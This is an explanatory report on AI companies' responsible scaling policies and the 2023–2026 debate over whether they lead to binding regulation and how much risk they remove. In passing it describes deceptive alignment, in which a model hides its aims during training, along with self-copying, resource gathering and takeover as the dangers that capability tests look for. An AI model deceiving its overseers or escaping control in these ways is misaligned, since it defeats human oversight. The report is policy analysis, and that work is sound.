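# Responsible scaling policies as a step toward AI regulation, and when to accept a weaker proposal

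## What a responsible scaling policy is, and the decision it puts to safety advocates

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI company states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and what it will do when its systems exceed those capabilities. Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm, such as security against theft of the model or filters on its answers. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making AI systems more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power but also by improving algorithms. The policies were voluntary at first. No law required a company to write one in 2023, and a company that wrote one could change it.

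Much of the idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and renamed itself METR in December 2023. The usual definition comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, had published the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from METR. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. Companies often call these later documents frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

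METR wanted RSPs to appeal both to people who seek a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. It reasoned that both groups could support them because a company that ties scaling to test results will stop if dangerous capabilities appear and continue if they don't. That argument depends on accurate tests, and METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk. METR wrote that it was not offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, and it edited that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it was.

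### The five parts of a policy

METR's list of what a good RSP should cover has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic's first policy combined them using AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that rise with a model's capability. Anthropic loosely modeled these on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous ability but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was the highest tier for which Anthropic wrote out the rules.

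Limits, commonly called capability thresholds, are observations that would indicate that further scaling has become unsafe. Anthropic set two for ASL-3, and meeting either one put a model at that level. A model met the misuse threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic deliberately left rival companies' models out of that comparison so that one developer's recklessness could not excuse another's. A model met the autonomy threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing the basic skills an AI would need to copy itself and gather resources without human help. A model also counted as ASL-3 if it could reach either threshold after extra tuning for less than 1% of what its training cost. Refusal training therefore didn't affect a model's level, since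 a thief could cheaply undo it.

Anthropic gave no figure for "substantially". *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended thresholds that outsiders could verify, stated as absolute levels of risk. In the literature IAPS surveyed, the highest rate that society should tolerate for events that kill a thousand or more people ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that.

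Protections are the safeguards required at each level of danger. METR gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the company cannot stop users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the right hardware can use to run a copy), it must secure them as well as it can and avoid developing more models of that kind until its security improves. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules also covered both security and deployment. Anthropic promised security measures that would make theft unlikely by hackers, terrorists and other attackers without state backing, and expensive for a state. Leading experts would spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks from the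 model, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed. Anthropic would also use automated misuse detection, ensure that records of the model's inputs and outputs were kept for at least 30 days, and promptly fix any newly found way around the safeguards.

Evaluation means testing often enough to catch a model before it crosses a limit. Anthropic promised tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It also aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 60 units, so the tests give a warning at 10. A model that passes at 9.9 faces its next test at 39.6, which is still below 60. This margin depends on correctly estimating where danger begins, and Anthropic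 conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

The response is what the company does when a model reaches a limit and the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made a pause commitment, promising to stop training or hold back new models until the safeguards were ready. If a test triggered a warning and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise, it would halt training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the warning was real, Anthropic would not resume training until the measures existed. If the model had already passed the limit, Anthropic would also lock down its weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund report.

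Anthropic's policy relied on the company's own governance for accountability. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter and note any deficiencies, and Anthropic would publish test results where possible. METR had asked for policies whose execution outsiders could verify. Even Christiano (2023), who strongly supported the idea in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wanted effective independent oversight of changes to the policy.

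In 2023 Anthropic had detailed rules for the lower safety levels but only early guesses for ASL-4 and above. It promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and compared this approach to building an airplane while flying it. The gap matters because Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. METR had also suggested that an RSP might commit a company to pause indefinitely if its system could cause human extinction.

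### Who argued about it in 2023

Much of the early argument took place in posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people worried about AI risk discuss policy. Four of the writers appear throughout the dispute, and each had something at stake.

METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. In his post about them, he wrote that he had recently spent time refining the idea and advocating for it. He didn't say whether he had any financial interests. He thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause AI development immediately, but that the risk was still low enough for a company or country to defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for noticing danger and reacting to it.

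Evan Hubinger said at the start of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He has since become the company's head of alignment stress-testing. He argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to campaign for that condition as part of an RSP. He wrote that people with no such condition want a stop, and that he sympathised with them but did not think a stop was realistic yet. He also wanted governments to adopt similar policies, with conditions as strong as campaigners could get.

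The largest declared financial interest belonged to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His *We're Not Ready* (2023) opens with his disclosure that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had worked for months to get companies to adopt RSPs, and he later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) between 10% and 90% if advanced AI came soon on the current path. He said the world would pause if it were up to him, but he backed RSPs as a compromise with people who worry less. A commenter under the post asked how much his conflicts of interest had to do with that choice.

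In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos wrote that he expected RSPs to do harm by default. Ordinary risk management first sets how likely and how severe a harm is acceptable, then brings the activity's risk within that limit, whereas an RSP starts from test results and never sets that limit. By his own account, Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international standards bodies, and several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, above all nuclear power. He mentioned no stake in an AI company, but he was recommending the approach he worked on himself.

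Interests like these matter most where an argument rests on the writer's judgement. In 2023, readers could not check whether RSPs would make regulation easier to pass, so they had to decide how far to trust the forecaster. Interests matter less for claims that anyone can look up, such as what Anthropic's policy required at ASL-3.

### The choice and its two payoffs

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That is a far higher bar than Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe, which is thousands of deaths, so a policy could work well against catastrophes and leave existential risk largely unchanged.

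Residual risk is the risk that remains after a measure takes effect. Christiano thought a very good RSP might cut risk tenfold, but he still found it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A commenter on Hubinger's post calculated that, with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

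A safety advocate can support a proposal of this kind as it stands, support it on conditions, or oppose it and campaign for something stronger. The same choice arises with a bill that mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own policies, and California, New York and the European Union now have laws that build on these policies. This report calls both the company policies and such bills weaker proposals. A stronger proposal would be a law that sets the required safeguards itself, requires approval before development, or halts development. In 2023, the stronger proposal most people had in mind was a pause, because an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, had called for at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

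Conditions can be modest or demanding. Campos asked companies to rename their RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to open each one by admitting that they could not show it to be sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. He also wanted a panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters to estimate and publish the yearly chance that a given state would steal an ASL-3 model. Outright opposition carries its own risk, because the campaign may win something other than what it asked for. Karnofsky guessed, with little confidence, that a US law halting larger training runs would probably do good even without international enforcement, but that a patchily enforced pause by executive order, likely to lapse with the next change of government, would do harm.

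Whether an RSP seems worth supporting depends heavily on what one compares it with. Christiano said he had mostly advocated voluntary RSPs where the likely alternative was less action, and even a weak policy improves on that. Many critics compared RSPs with a moratorium or a strict law, which made the same policy look like a poor choice. The right comparison depends on what would happen if advocates withheld their support, which can vary by year and by legislature.

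Backing a weaker proposal can help in two ways. It may lower risk directly, by making a company build safeguards sooner or hold back a model that it would otherwise have released. It may also lead to better law later, by giving officials working examples to copy and experienced people to hire. These benefits don't always occur together. A policy that changes nothing inside the company might still give legislators a useful template. A policy that makes its own company safer might persuade legislators that no law is needed, and that harm could outweigh the direct benefit. Christiano believed that RSPs would help in both ways, but wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought that they would make regulation harder.

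## Setting out the claim that voluntary policies lead to binding law

The stepping-stone claim is that adopting voluntary policies now makes effective binding regulation more likely later. This political forecast depends on companies adopting policies, the policies becoming good ones, legislators turning them into law, and the law mandating whatever safety turns out to require. A reader can accept most of these steps and still reject the claim because one seems unlikely.

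### Hubinger's sequence

Hubinger set out the most detailed version of this claim in October 2023, in *RSPs are pauses done right*. His argument rests on a distinction between capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to another computer, and safety evaluations, which check when it would try. Hubinger thought that careful engineers could already run reliable capability evaluations, but that nobody knew how to run reliable safety evaluations. He expected safety evaluations to require tests of understanding, in which developers show that they know what is happening inside a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers. His main example was deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while concealing different aims.

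His story then runs as follows:

1. Companies publish RSPs that set conditions for stopping and resuming scaling.
2. While models are still fairly weak, capability evaluations do almost all the work, by showing that a model could not take over even if it tried. Every RSP admits that nobody yet knows what would show that a stronger model is safe.
3. Governments see the system operating and use it as the basis for hard regulation.
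4. Researchers work out how to test understanding before anyone has to write the exact rules for models that might be capable of takeover.
5. Governments make those tests mandatory for such models.
6. Companies either pass, through progress in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), or stay blocked and have to move resources from scaling into that research.

Hubinger described this as one possible way to succeed and said he did not expect it to happen by default. It could fail if too few companies published policies, or if the policies committed them to the wrong things. It could also fail if governments never made RSPs mandatory, or did not require tests of understanding once good ones existed. The last possibility especially worried him, though he thought it would be fairly easy to persuade people that a company should understand what its AI is doing.

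The whole sequence is less likely to happen than any single step in it. If, for illustration, there were five steps and each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about 33% of the time. This isn't a reason to reject the approach, because a campaign for a moratorium also needs a series of things to go right, and a sequence that fails at a late step may still produce something useful. For example, a law that made companies secure their models against theft would be worth having even if nobody ever worked out how to test for deceptive alignment.

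### Getting companies to commit

Hubinger had several reasons for starting with companies. In his experience, approaching them had produced more progress than approaching governments, though he saw no reason not to do both. He thought that an RSP gave companies a specific request they could accept or refuse, whereas "pause" left them unsure what to do. An RSP's strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous could also accept an RSP easily, because they would expect its thresholds never to restrict anything.

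A company can easily promise to limit its future profits, but the promise becomes harder to keep once those profits are at stake, which is also when it matters. An easily won commitment is therefore weak evidence that the company will give up the profits later.

Karnofsky, like METR, expected RSPs to appeal to people who disagreed about the risks of AI. Some thought the risks were far-fetched. Others thought they were real but manageable, and believed safety research needed more capable models. Others thought they were real but small compared with the danger of the United States losing its lead. Karnofsky thought all of them could support pausing if specific dangers appeared, without having to agree that only those dangers could justify a pause. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to accept that a pause needs preparation, because they could revise the conditions for pausing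 later. He expected a broader consensus to make well-designed and well-enforced law easier to get. Campos objected that this coalition left out everyone more worried than Karnofsky. The dispute about compromise continued well beyond 2023.

Hubinger also argued that early wins build influence. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he quoted an essay about American presidents and Congress. According to the essay, researchers have found that presidents who pass legislation then have an easier time passing more, rather than using up a fixed stock of influence. On this view, safety advocates would do better to win something modest and build on it than to save their influence for one decisive law.

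The comparison with presidents is imperfect because a president who wins a vote gets the credit, while several groups could claim credit for an RSP. Advocates gain influence if officials decide that advocates can get things done. But if officials decide instead that Anthropic is a responsible company, Anthropic gains the influence, and it may want a weaker law than the advocates do.

One commenter under Hubinger's post suggested that each company publish two policies, one for acting alone and one for acting under an agreement with its competitors, to reveal what it would really accept. A company that refused strict conditions even in the second case could no longer blame competition. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought that US antitrust law currently made such agreements impossible and that the White House would have to create an exemption. Another commenter thought companies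 should go ahead anyway and fight any antitrust case in court.

### Whether first drafts improve

Advocates of RSPs mostly agreed that the first ones were inadequate, so they were relying on later versions to be better. Karnofsky thought it would be very hard to design a law that reduced AI risk as much as possible, or to design the global pause he would have preferred. When something is hard to design, his instinct is to have someone make a first attempt, learn from its failures and revise it. Companies could begin that process at once, whereas legislation might take a very long time.

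Hubinger was more specific about what a good policy needed. Testers should fine-tune a model (train it further on the task in question) before concluding that it lacks a capability. The company should give evidence that it will test properly, such as a commitment to use an outside auditor. The policy should also include an explicit placeholder for the safety tests for takeover-capable models, to be filled in later.

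A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* criticized that gap. The commenter argued that if companies put off writing the rules for dangerous models, they will appear to be choosing the strictest measures they can achieve while continuing to scale, when they should be choosing measures that are clearly sufficient. Hubinger replied that nobody yet had a measure of understanding that was hard to game, so any rule written in 2023 would be easy to game too. He is probably right about the measurement problem, but delay is still risky. By the time a company fills the gap, it may have a valuable model waiting for approval, and it will have more reason to choose a test the model can pass.

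Campos challenged the expectation that the policies would improve. Supporters kept saying that the current policies were only a first version, so he asked for an example, from any industry, of a safety framework that had improved substantially within about five years. Aviation safety improved greatly, but over decades and "crashes after crashes". He wrote that RSP advocates should say so if they were counting on accidents to force improvement, or assuming that dangerous AI was a long way off.

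Karnofsky replied that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies often update their own policies faster. That is plausible, but Campos had asked about improvement, not speed. A company can weaken its policy as quickly as it can strengthen it, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two and a half years after making it.

Another defender of RSPs gave two reasons to expect the policies to last. Large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them, and a company that advertises its safety practices may be liable for deception if it doesn't follow them. These reasons suggest that a safety team will survive and that a company will avoid openly breaking its word, but the company could still publish a weaker policy and follow that instead.

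### How a policy might become a law

Christiano described several ways in which RSPs could help legislators. They provide information about what companies already do, which officials can use to design or justify a rule. If one developer tests its models every three months, for instance, another will struggle to claim that such testing is impossible. Published policies also give outsiders a text to criticise, so the rules can improve step by step. RSPs build momentum and make it respectable to think that AI development may need serious precautions. Lastly, people who carry out the policies develop procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation would need, since a government can't enforce a testing requirement if nobody knows how to run the tests.

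These mechanisms are all reasonable, but the argument includes no measurement of their effect. Christiano wrote that he was not an expert in this area and that people with more policy experience seemed to him to broadly agree. That impression mattered a good deal, because he would have had reservations without it.

Hubinger wrote that voluntary commitments are historically one of the best ways to shape regulation, though he named no cases. He thought governments are very good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the companies have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are "charging ahead recklessly", because the obvious solution is to require the 20% to do what the 80% already do. The committed companies might welcome the law, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

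The mechanism depends on the committed companies keeping their standards while they wait for the law. A company falling behind a reckless competitor can ask the government to restrain the competitor, or it can lower its own standards, which is quicker and entirely within its control. The mechanism is also much better at spreading a standard than at raising one, because if the 80% have weak policies, the obvious solution is to require weak policies of everyone.

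Karnofsky recognised the danger that governments might decline to regulate because companies already had RSPs, or might simply write the RSPs into law when they should do more. He argued that if there is strong political support for going beyond what companies want, legislators will treat the companies' policies as a minimum and add to them. If there is little support, he thought, the law was never going to be strict, and having conditional pauses in industry standards at all is a major benefit. He concluded that the risk was fairly low and worth taking. He also thought that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

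The argument works if political support is already fixed when the RSPs appear. But suppose some legislators are undecided. They are worried about AI and would vote for a strict bill if it were the only option, but then a respected company shows them a policy that seems to deal with the problem. The policy has then reduced support for the strict bill, which neither of Karnofsky's cases allows for. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence from other industries and from actual AI bills.

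### The frame and the window

Akash, commenting on Karnofsky's post, argued that some improvements on the status quo do harm overall. Both of his reasons concern what happens when governments take up an RSP.

The first was that an RSP could entrench the wrong approach. As Akash saw it, companies had refused to accept having to show that scaling is safe, so RSP advocates had settled for letting them continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. He didn't want regulators to build on that, and he thought that governments might be willing to begin with something stricter. The two approaches differ most when the tests are poor, because a company with unclear evidence can continue under the permissive rule but must stop if it has to prove safety.

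Another commenter replied that a good RSP does put the burden of proof on the company, because the company must argue that each risky step is safe before taking it. "We tested this model and it lacks the dangerous abilities" is one such argument. He thought this argument kept the overall risk below 1% for as long as it applied. He also admitted that it would fail once models became capable enough, and that it was unclear whether companies would then produce good arguments or regulators would insist on them. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on what a particular policy or law requires once tests no longer provide reassurance.

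A commenter under Hubinger's post did not want governments to adopt two further assumptions he found in RSPs. One was that companies could keep scaling in the near term, before any test was triggered, with only trivial risk of extinction. The other was that there would be a substantial period when models were dangerous enough to trigger the tests but not to threaten humanity. He accepted that the conditions for ending a pause might look much like an RSP, but he wanted the moratorium first, lasting until there were widely and internationally acceptable RSPs.

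Akash's other reason was that political attention is limited. In late 2023 the British prime minister was about to host a summit on AI risk, US senators were holding hearings, and prominent AI scientists were warning the public. Akash thought the British government wanted something substantive to show voters. If companies offered it a weak solution, it could announce that it had acted responsibly and move on. That might leave the world worse off than if safety advocates had united behind something stronger.

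A supporter of RSPs answered this point in a comment on Campos's post. He argued that as AI affects the economy more, new opportunities to pass laws will come in rapid succession, and advocates can use them to strengthen whatever they won earlier. He thought the critics were assuming that dangerous AI would arrive so soon that nobody would have another chance to legislate.

A central question in the disagreement is how many chances legislators will have to strengthen a weak first law before dangerous AI arrives. They could revise it many times if they return to the subject every year or two and dangerous AI is fifteen years away, but not at all if they return every five years and dangerous AI is four years away. To improve the law, advocates also have to be stronger at the next opportunity, but a company that has adapted comfortably to a weak law may spend more on defending it than it spent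 on the original bill.

Akash's argument, too, holds only if something stronger was achievable in 2023. Hubinger thought that a full stop was not yet realistic. A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* objected that the chance of a moratorium depends partly on what advocates do, so when groups like Anthropic and METR call one unrealistic, they make it less realistic. Hubinger replied that he was very happy to see people pushing for strong measures and only wanted to make their requests more concrete. His reply was friendly but did not answer the objection, because an influential person who publicly forecasts failure affects the outcome, even if the forecast is honest and correct.

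### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. A commenter under Christiano's post argued that RSPs support it. He said Anthropic had invented its own framework for managing risk while ignoring more comprehensive existing ones. If Anthropic and other companies then persuaded governments to enforce that framework, he warned, people would believe they were safe when they were not.

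Campos described how this might happen without open dishonesty. A government could copy an ambitious version of an RSP, which he would support, or a weak one, which he would not. He expected companies to push hard for the weak version by saying that a pause was unrealistic, would harm innovation or would lose an international race. Officials would have trouble telling the versions apart because they differ in technical details and neither quantifies its risk. The weak version would tempt them because it appears to offer safety without slowing anything down.

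Commenters on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* raised similar worries. One feared policies that would seem plausibly adequate to governments but were not, and thought these much worse than clearly inadequate ones. Another described a scenario in which advocates win a rule that they expect to cause a pause later. When the time comes, the companies interpret the rule differently and press forward with the regulator's backing, because they are doing everything practical and reasonable.

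Hubinger agreed with both worries. He said they were part of why he wrote, because he wanted more public scrutiny and pressure on RSPs, and he believed that good policy work could get good ones from companies and governments. Voluntary policies may therefore lead to good law, but on his account only if enough people independent of the industry examine them and push for more. The advice to support RSPs is incomplete without a plan for who will do that work and who will pay for it.

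### Tests that nobody can run yet

Most of the political argument concerned how to get from company policies to a first law. Hubinger's sequence goes further and depends on researchers inventing tests of understanding and governments requiring them.

A commenter on Hubinger's post feared that demands for measurable standards would produce the wrong measurements. The commenter compared AI safety with neuroscience, where researchers studying attention can easily measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain. They publish many experiments that vary the number of green blocks on a screen, but privately admit that they still have little idea what attention is. If AI companies have to produce safety metrics before anyone understands their systems, they may likewise produce numbers that convince everyone, including themselves, that they know more than they do.

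Hubinger answered that his proposal already separated trustworthy tests from untrustworthy ones and left the second group unspecified. He conceded that his story fails if nobody solves the problem, but thought it unfair to criticise him for assuming a solution, because every story of success currently has to assume one. A third commenter disagreed, arguing that an unstated assumption deserves criticism even from people with no alternative, because the criticism makes it visible.

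People also disagreed about whether the solution would come in time. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote under *RSPs are pauses done right* that developers were not close to showing that a model would never attempt harm. He doubted that theory or interpretability would make this possible even if the total research effort to date doubled several times. He was more hopeful about showing that a model could not do harm even if it tried. He thought this approach might support "barely acceptable" safety arguments for AI of roughly human ability. By that he meant perhaps a 1% to 5% chance of doom each year, which would be a very different outcome from the one Hubinger described.

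Even the existing capability tests might not stay reliable. Hubinger expected dangerous capabilities to rise together, so that measuring almost any of them would be enough, and advocates could choose the ones that policymakers found most alarming. He added that researchers could check this and change course if it was wrong. A commenter pointed out that the capabilities might stop rising together once companies need to pass a test, because companies will try to suppress the capability being tested while other dangerous ones may continue to grow.

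If the tests of understanding are late, Hubinger's plan requires governments to keep companies blocked until someone invents them, a halt with no known end date. Hubinger thought a full stop was unrealistic in 2023 partly because it required companies and governments to give up too much present value. After years of further growth, they would have far more to give up. His answer was that a full stop would most likely come about through the same sequence, with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet. By then there would be a regulator, an accepted principle and a law. Whether those would outweigh the larger sums of money is the hardest part of the forecast to judge, because nothing comparable has happened.

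### The forecast in early 2025

At the start of 2025, a reviewer revisited *RSPs are pauses done right* and concluded that events had made the plan look worse. He thought 80% of companies were unlikely to have a reasonable RSP if powerful AI came soon. Even Anthropic, well over a year after publishing its policy, had not added the requirements for ASL-4. Even if 80% of companies did adopt reasonable RSPs, he thought the political climate might prevent a durable law covering at least the American ones. The EU's AI Act came closest to such a law, but he doubted the EU had enough leverage over technology companies and thought they might ignore unreasonable parts of the act or leave the European market.

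The reviewer still considered purely voluntary RSPs reasonable and useful, provided that a company says openly when it would proceed without adequate safety. He objected to the post's title because he thought "pauses done right" was wrong for voluntary RSPs, though roughly right for RSPs imposed through international regulation. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step in his account. The reviewer agreed that the post stressed regulation, but said the title still implied something else.

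A later commenter in the same discussion thought RSPs had been adopted as voluntary commitments but not really as regulation, except perhaps through the EU's codes of practice. By March 2026, a dozen companies had published some kind of policy. That number was better than the reviewer had feared, but he had asked for reasonable policies, and we can't tell from the number how many are reasonable. Similarly, California and New York have passed laws, but a law can build on company policies without requiring more than they do.

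The links can at least be checked one at a time. The observations below would bear on each of them.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most leading companies adopt a policy | The companies behind most of the largest training runs publish capability thresholds and say what they will do on reaching them | A leading developer publishes nothing, or publishes a policy without thresholds |
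| The policies improve | Later versions have more exact thresholds, stricter safeguards and more outside checking | Companies remove or loosen commitments as their models approach the thresholds |
| Governments turn the policies into binding law | Legislators use them as a minimum and add required safeguards with penalties | Legislators cite them as a reason to reject a stricter bill, or require only that companies publish them |
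| Researchers learn to test understanding in time | Independent testers reliably find hidden aims that someone else has deliberately trained into a model | Companies build models that might be capable of takeover while still relying on tests of behaviour |
| Governments require those tests and enforce them | A regulator blocks a valuable model that fails, and keeps it blocked despite lobbying | A regulator accepts an easier test because no company can pass the original one |

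## Estimating how much risk a policy removes by itself

A responsible scaling policy could lower risk even if no government copied it. The company might notice a dangerous model sooner, guard it better or hold it back. This direct effect is the difference between the risk with the policy and the risk if the company had not adopted one. Nobody can observe both, so any estimate depends partly on a guess about what the company would have done anyway.

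### Christiano's tenfold estimate

In the best-known estimate, from 2023, Christiano thought a very good, well-implemented RSP might cut risk tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe. He also expected that realistic safeguard requirements would then lead developers to either manage the danger or pause, because inadequate safeguards would be easier to recognise by then.

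If the risk of extinction started at 10%, a tenfold cut would leave 1%, which Christiano accepted was still a lot. He added that a more pessimistic person might put the risk of global catastrophe at 10% or more even if every developer had a very good RSP.

The estimate of a tenfold cut in risk depends on both the warning and the response working. Christiano wrote in the comments that a standard need not reliably identify safe systems, as long as it labels more than 90% of unsafe systems "unsafe". If it catches exactly 90% and developers avert every catastrophe they are warned about, a tenth of the risk remains. If they succeed only 80% of the time, the policy removes 72% of the risk, which is about a 3.6-fold cut.

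Christiano thought there was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method basically agreed, but thought the details mattered. Testers had to count a task as passed if the model succeeded even 10% of the time, spend about $1,000 of computing on each task, and fine-tune the model on similar tasks first. A company that ran a cheaper test under the same name could miss the danger.

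The tenfold figure also depends on much more than a company policy. When a commenter challenged it, Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". He had in mind export controls on countries that refused to join, and a great deal of political will, though less than an immediate global moratorium would take. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate what one company achieves by adopting a policy on its own.

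To estimate how much risk one company's policy removes, we also need to know how much of the total risk comes from that company and how much of its caution is due to the policy. Suppose the company accounts for a quarter of the risk, its tests catch 90% of dangers, its response works 80% of the time, and it would have made half of those responses without a policy. The policy then removes 9% of the total risk. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, but a policy can work well inside one company and still barely change the total. The effect would be smaller still if a less careful competitor took over the work that the company gave up.

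### If alignment is very hard

The commenter who challenged Christiano called the tenfold claim "wild". He thought that whether AI turns out well depends largely on how hard alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) is, which a policy doesn't change. He expected even almost perfect tests to produce a pause of a few years at most, and he doubted that the extra work done in that time would often turn failure into success.

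If he is right, a policy reduces risk least in the cases where the risk is greatest. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard. Without a policy, the chance of catastrophe is 20% in the moderate case and 80% in the very hard case, for an average of 50%. A policy cuts the risk tenfold in the moderate case, to 2%, but only to 70% in the very hard case, because the extra time isn't enough. The average falls to 36%, a cut of about 1.4-fold, and 35 of those 36 percentage points come from the very hard case.

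Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely hard, a very good RSP would lead to a much longer pause, because the safeguards would stay inadequate. He thought a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would also put about a thousand times more effort into the problem than a careless one. If that effort still failed, he saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off AI development for many years, long enough for other technologies or new institutions to change the situation.

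Christiano was also sympathetic to the view that more than a tenth of the risk comes from cases where developers would have to build AI in a fundamentally different way. A policy that did nothing in those cases could not cut the total risk tenfold, however well it worked elsewhere. He answered that strict requirements could make the dangerous methods impractical and force developers to look for others.

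After another participant argued that national and international policies can have very large effects, the sceptic raised his estimate of the risk reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold, which means removing a fifth of the risk. This reduced their disagreement but did not resolve it. The sceptic had also forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, but he disowned that forecast in March 2026.

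Christiano's reply is strong for a pause that governments enforce, since such a pause could last as long as the problem does. It is much weaker for a voluntary policy, because a company acting alone cannot halt an industry for years, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. The sceptic's figure is therefore a better starting point than Christiano's for a purely voluntary policy, and it may still be too high, because the sceptic was also discussing strong regulation.

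### The comparison with ordinary risk management

Campos thought nobody could use the policies' contents to make a serious estimate of the remaining risk. He compared METR's five-part outline with ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. An organisation that follows the standard decides how much risk it may take, looks for everything that could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how severe each problem is. It then changes its plans until the risk falls within the limit, and keeps monitoring and reporting it.

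Campos found no stated limit in the RSPs. One possible threshold METR had suggested was a model that would let most people with a life-sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as effectively as a specialist with a PhD could without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of those graduates could do it. Nobody can answer that without first stating the highest acceptable probability of a given number of deaths.

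He also found no systematic search for risks. The companies tested for a few dangers they had already thought of, and he noted that they did not seem to consider how several capabilities might combine. He wrote that nuclear power accidents are strikingly unexpected. The engineers at Chernobyl had not believed that the accident they caused was possible.

Campos's third complaint was that Anthropic's policy gave no probabilities. In it, Anthropic called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive in the real world if it tried to copy itself, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand. Vague wording also protects the company after a disaster, since no one can tell whether an "unlikely" event came from bad management or bad luck.

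American nuclear regulation sets an explicit limit on risk. By the figures Campos quoted, a reactor design must have a core-damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers about the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system. Several gave answers above 1%, and the highest was 5%. A 1% yearly chance is a hundred times the regulator's limit for core damage, which may kill nobody. But Campos informally polled people he knew, so their answers are much better evidence of disagreement with Anthropic than of the true risk.

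One objection is that engineers understand reactors, whereas any probability for an AI catastrophe would be a guess. Campos answered that the nuclear industry began estimating such probabilities in the 1970s, when it had few accidents to learn from, and that doing so made the industry more careful. He also conceded that the ISO standards were inadequate for AI, and that risk managers from the medical-device industry considered them extremely weak. The strongest part of his case is the stated limit, because a company can say what risk it would accept without knowing how large the risk is. Anyone can then ask whether the company's evidence comes close to showing that it has stayed within the limit.

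Defenders of RSPs thought capability tests had already shown that the models of 2023 lacked the dangerous abilities. This argument was reasonable for models well below the thresholds, and it didn't require an exact probability.

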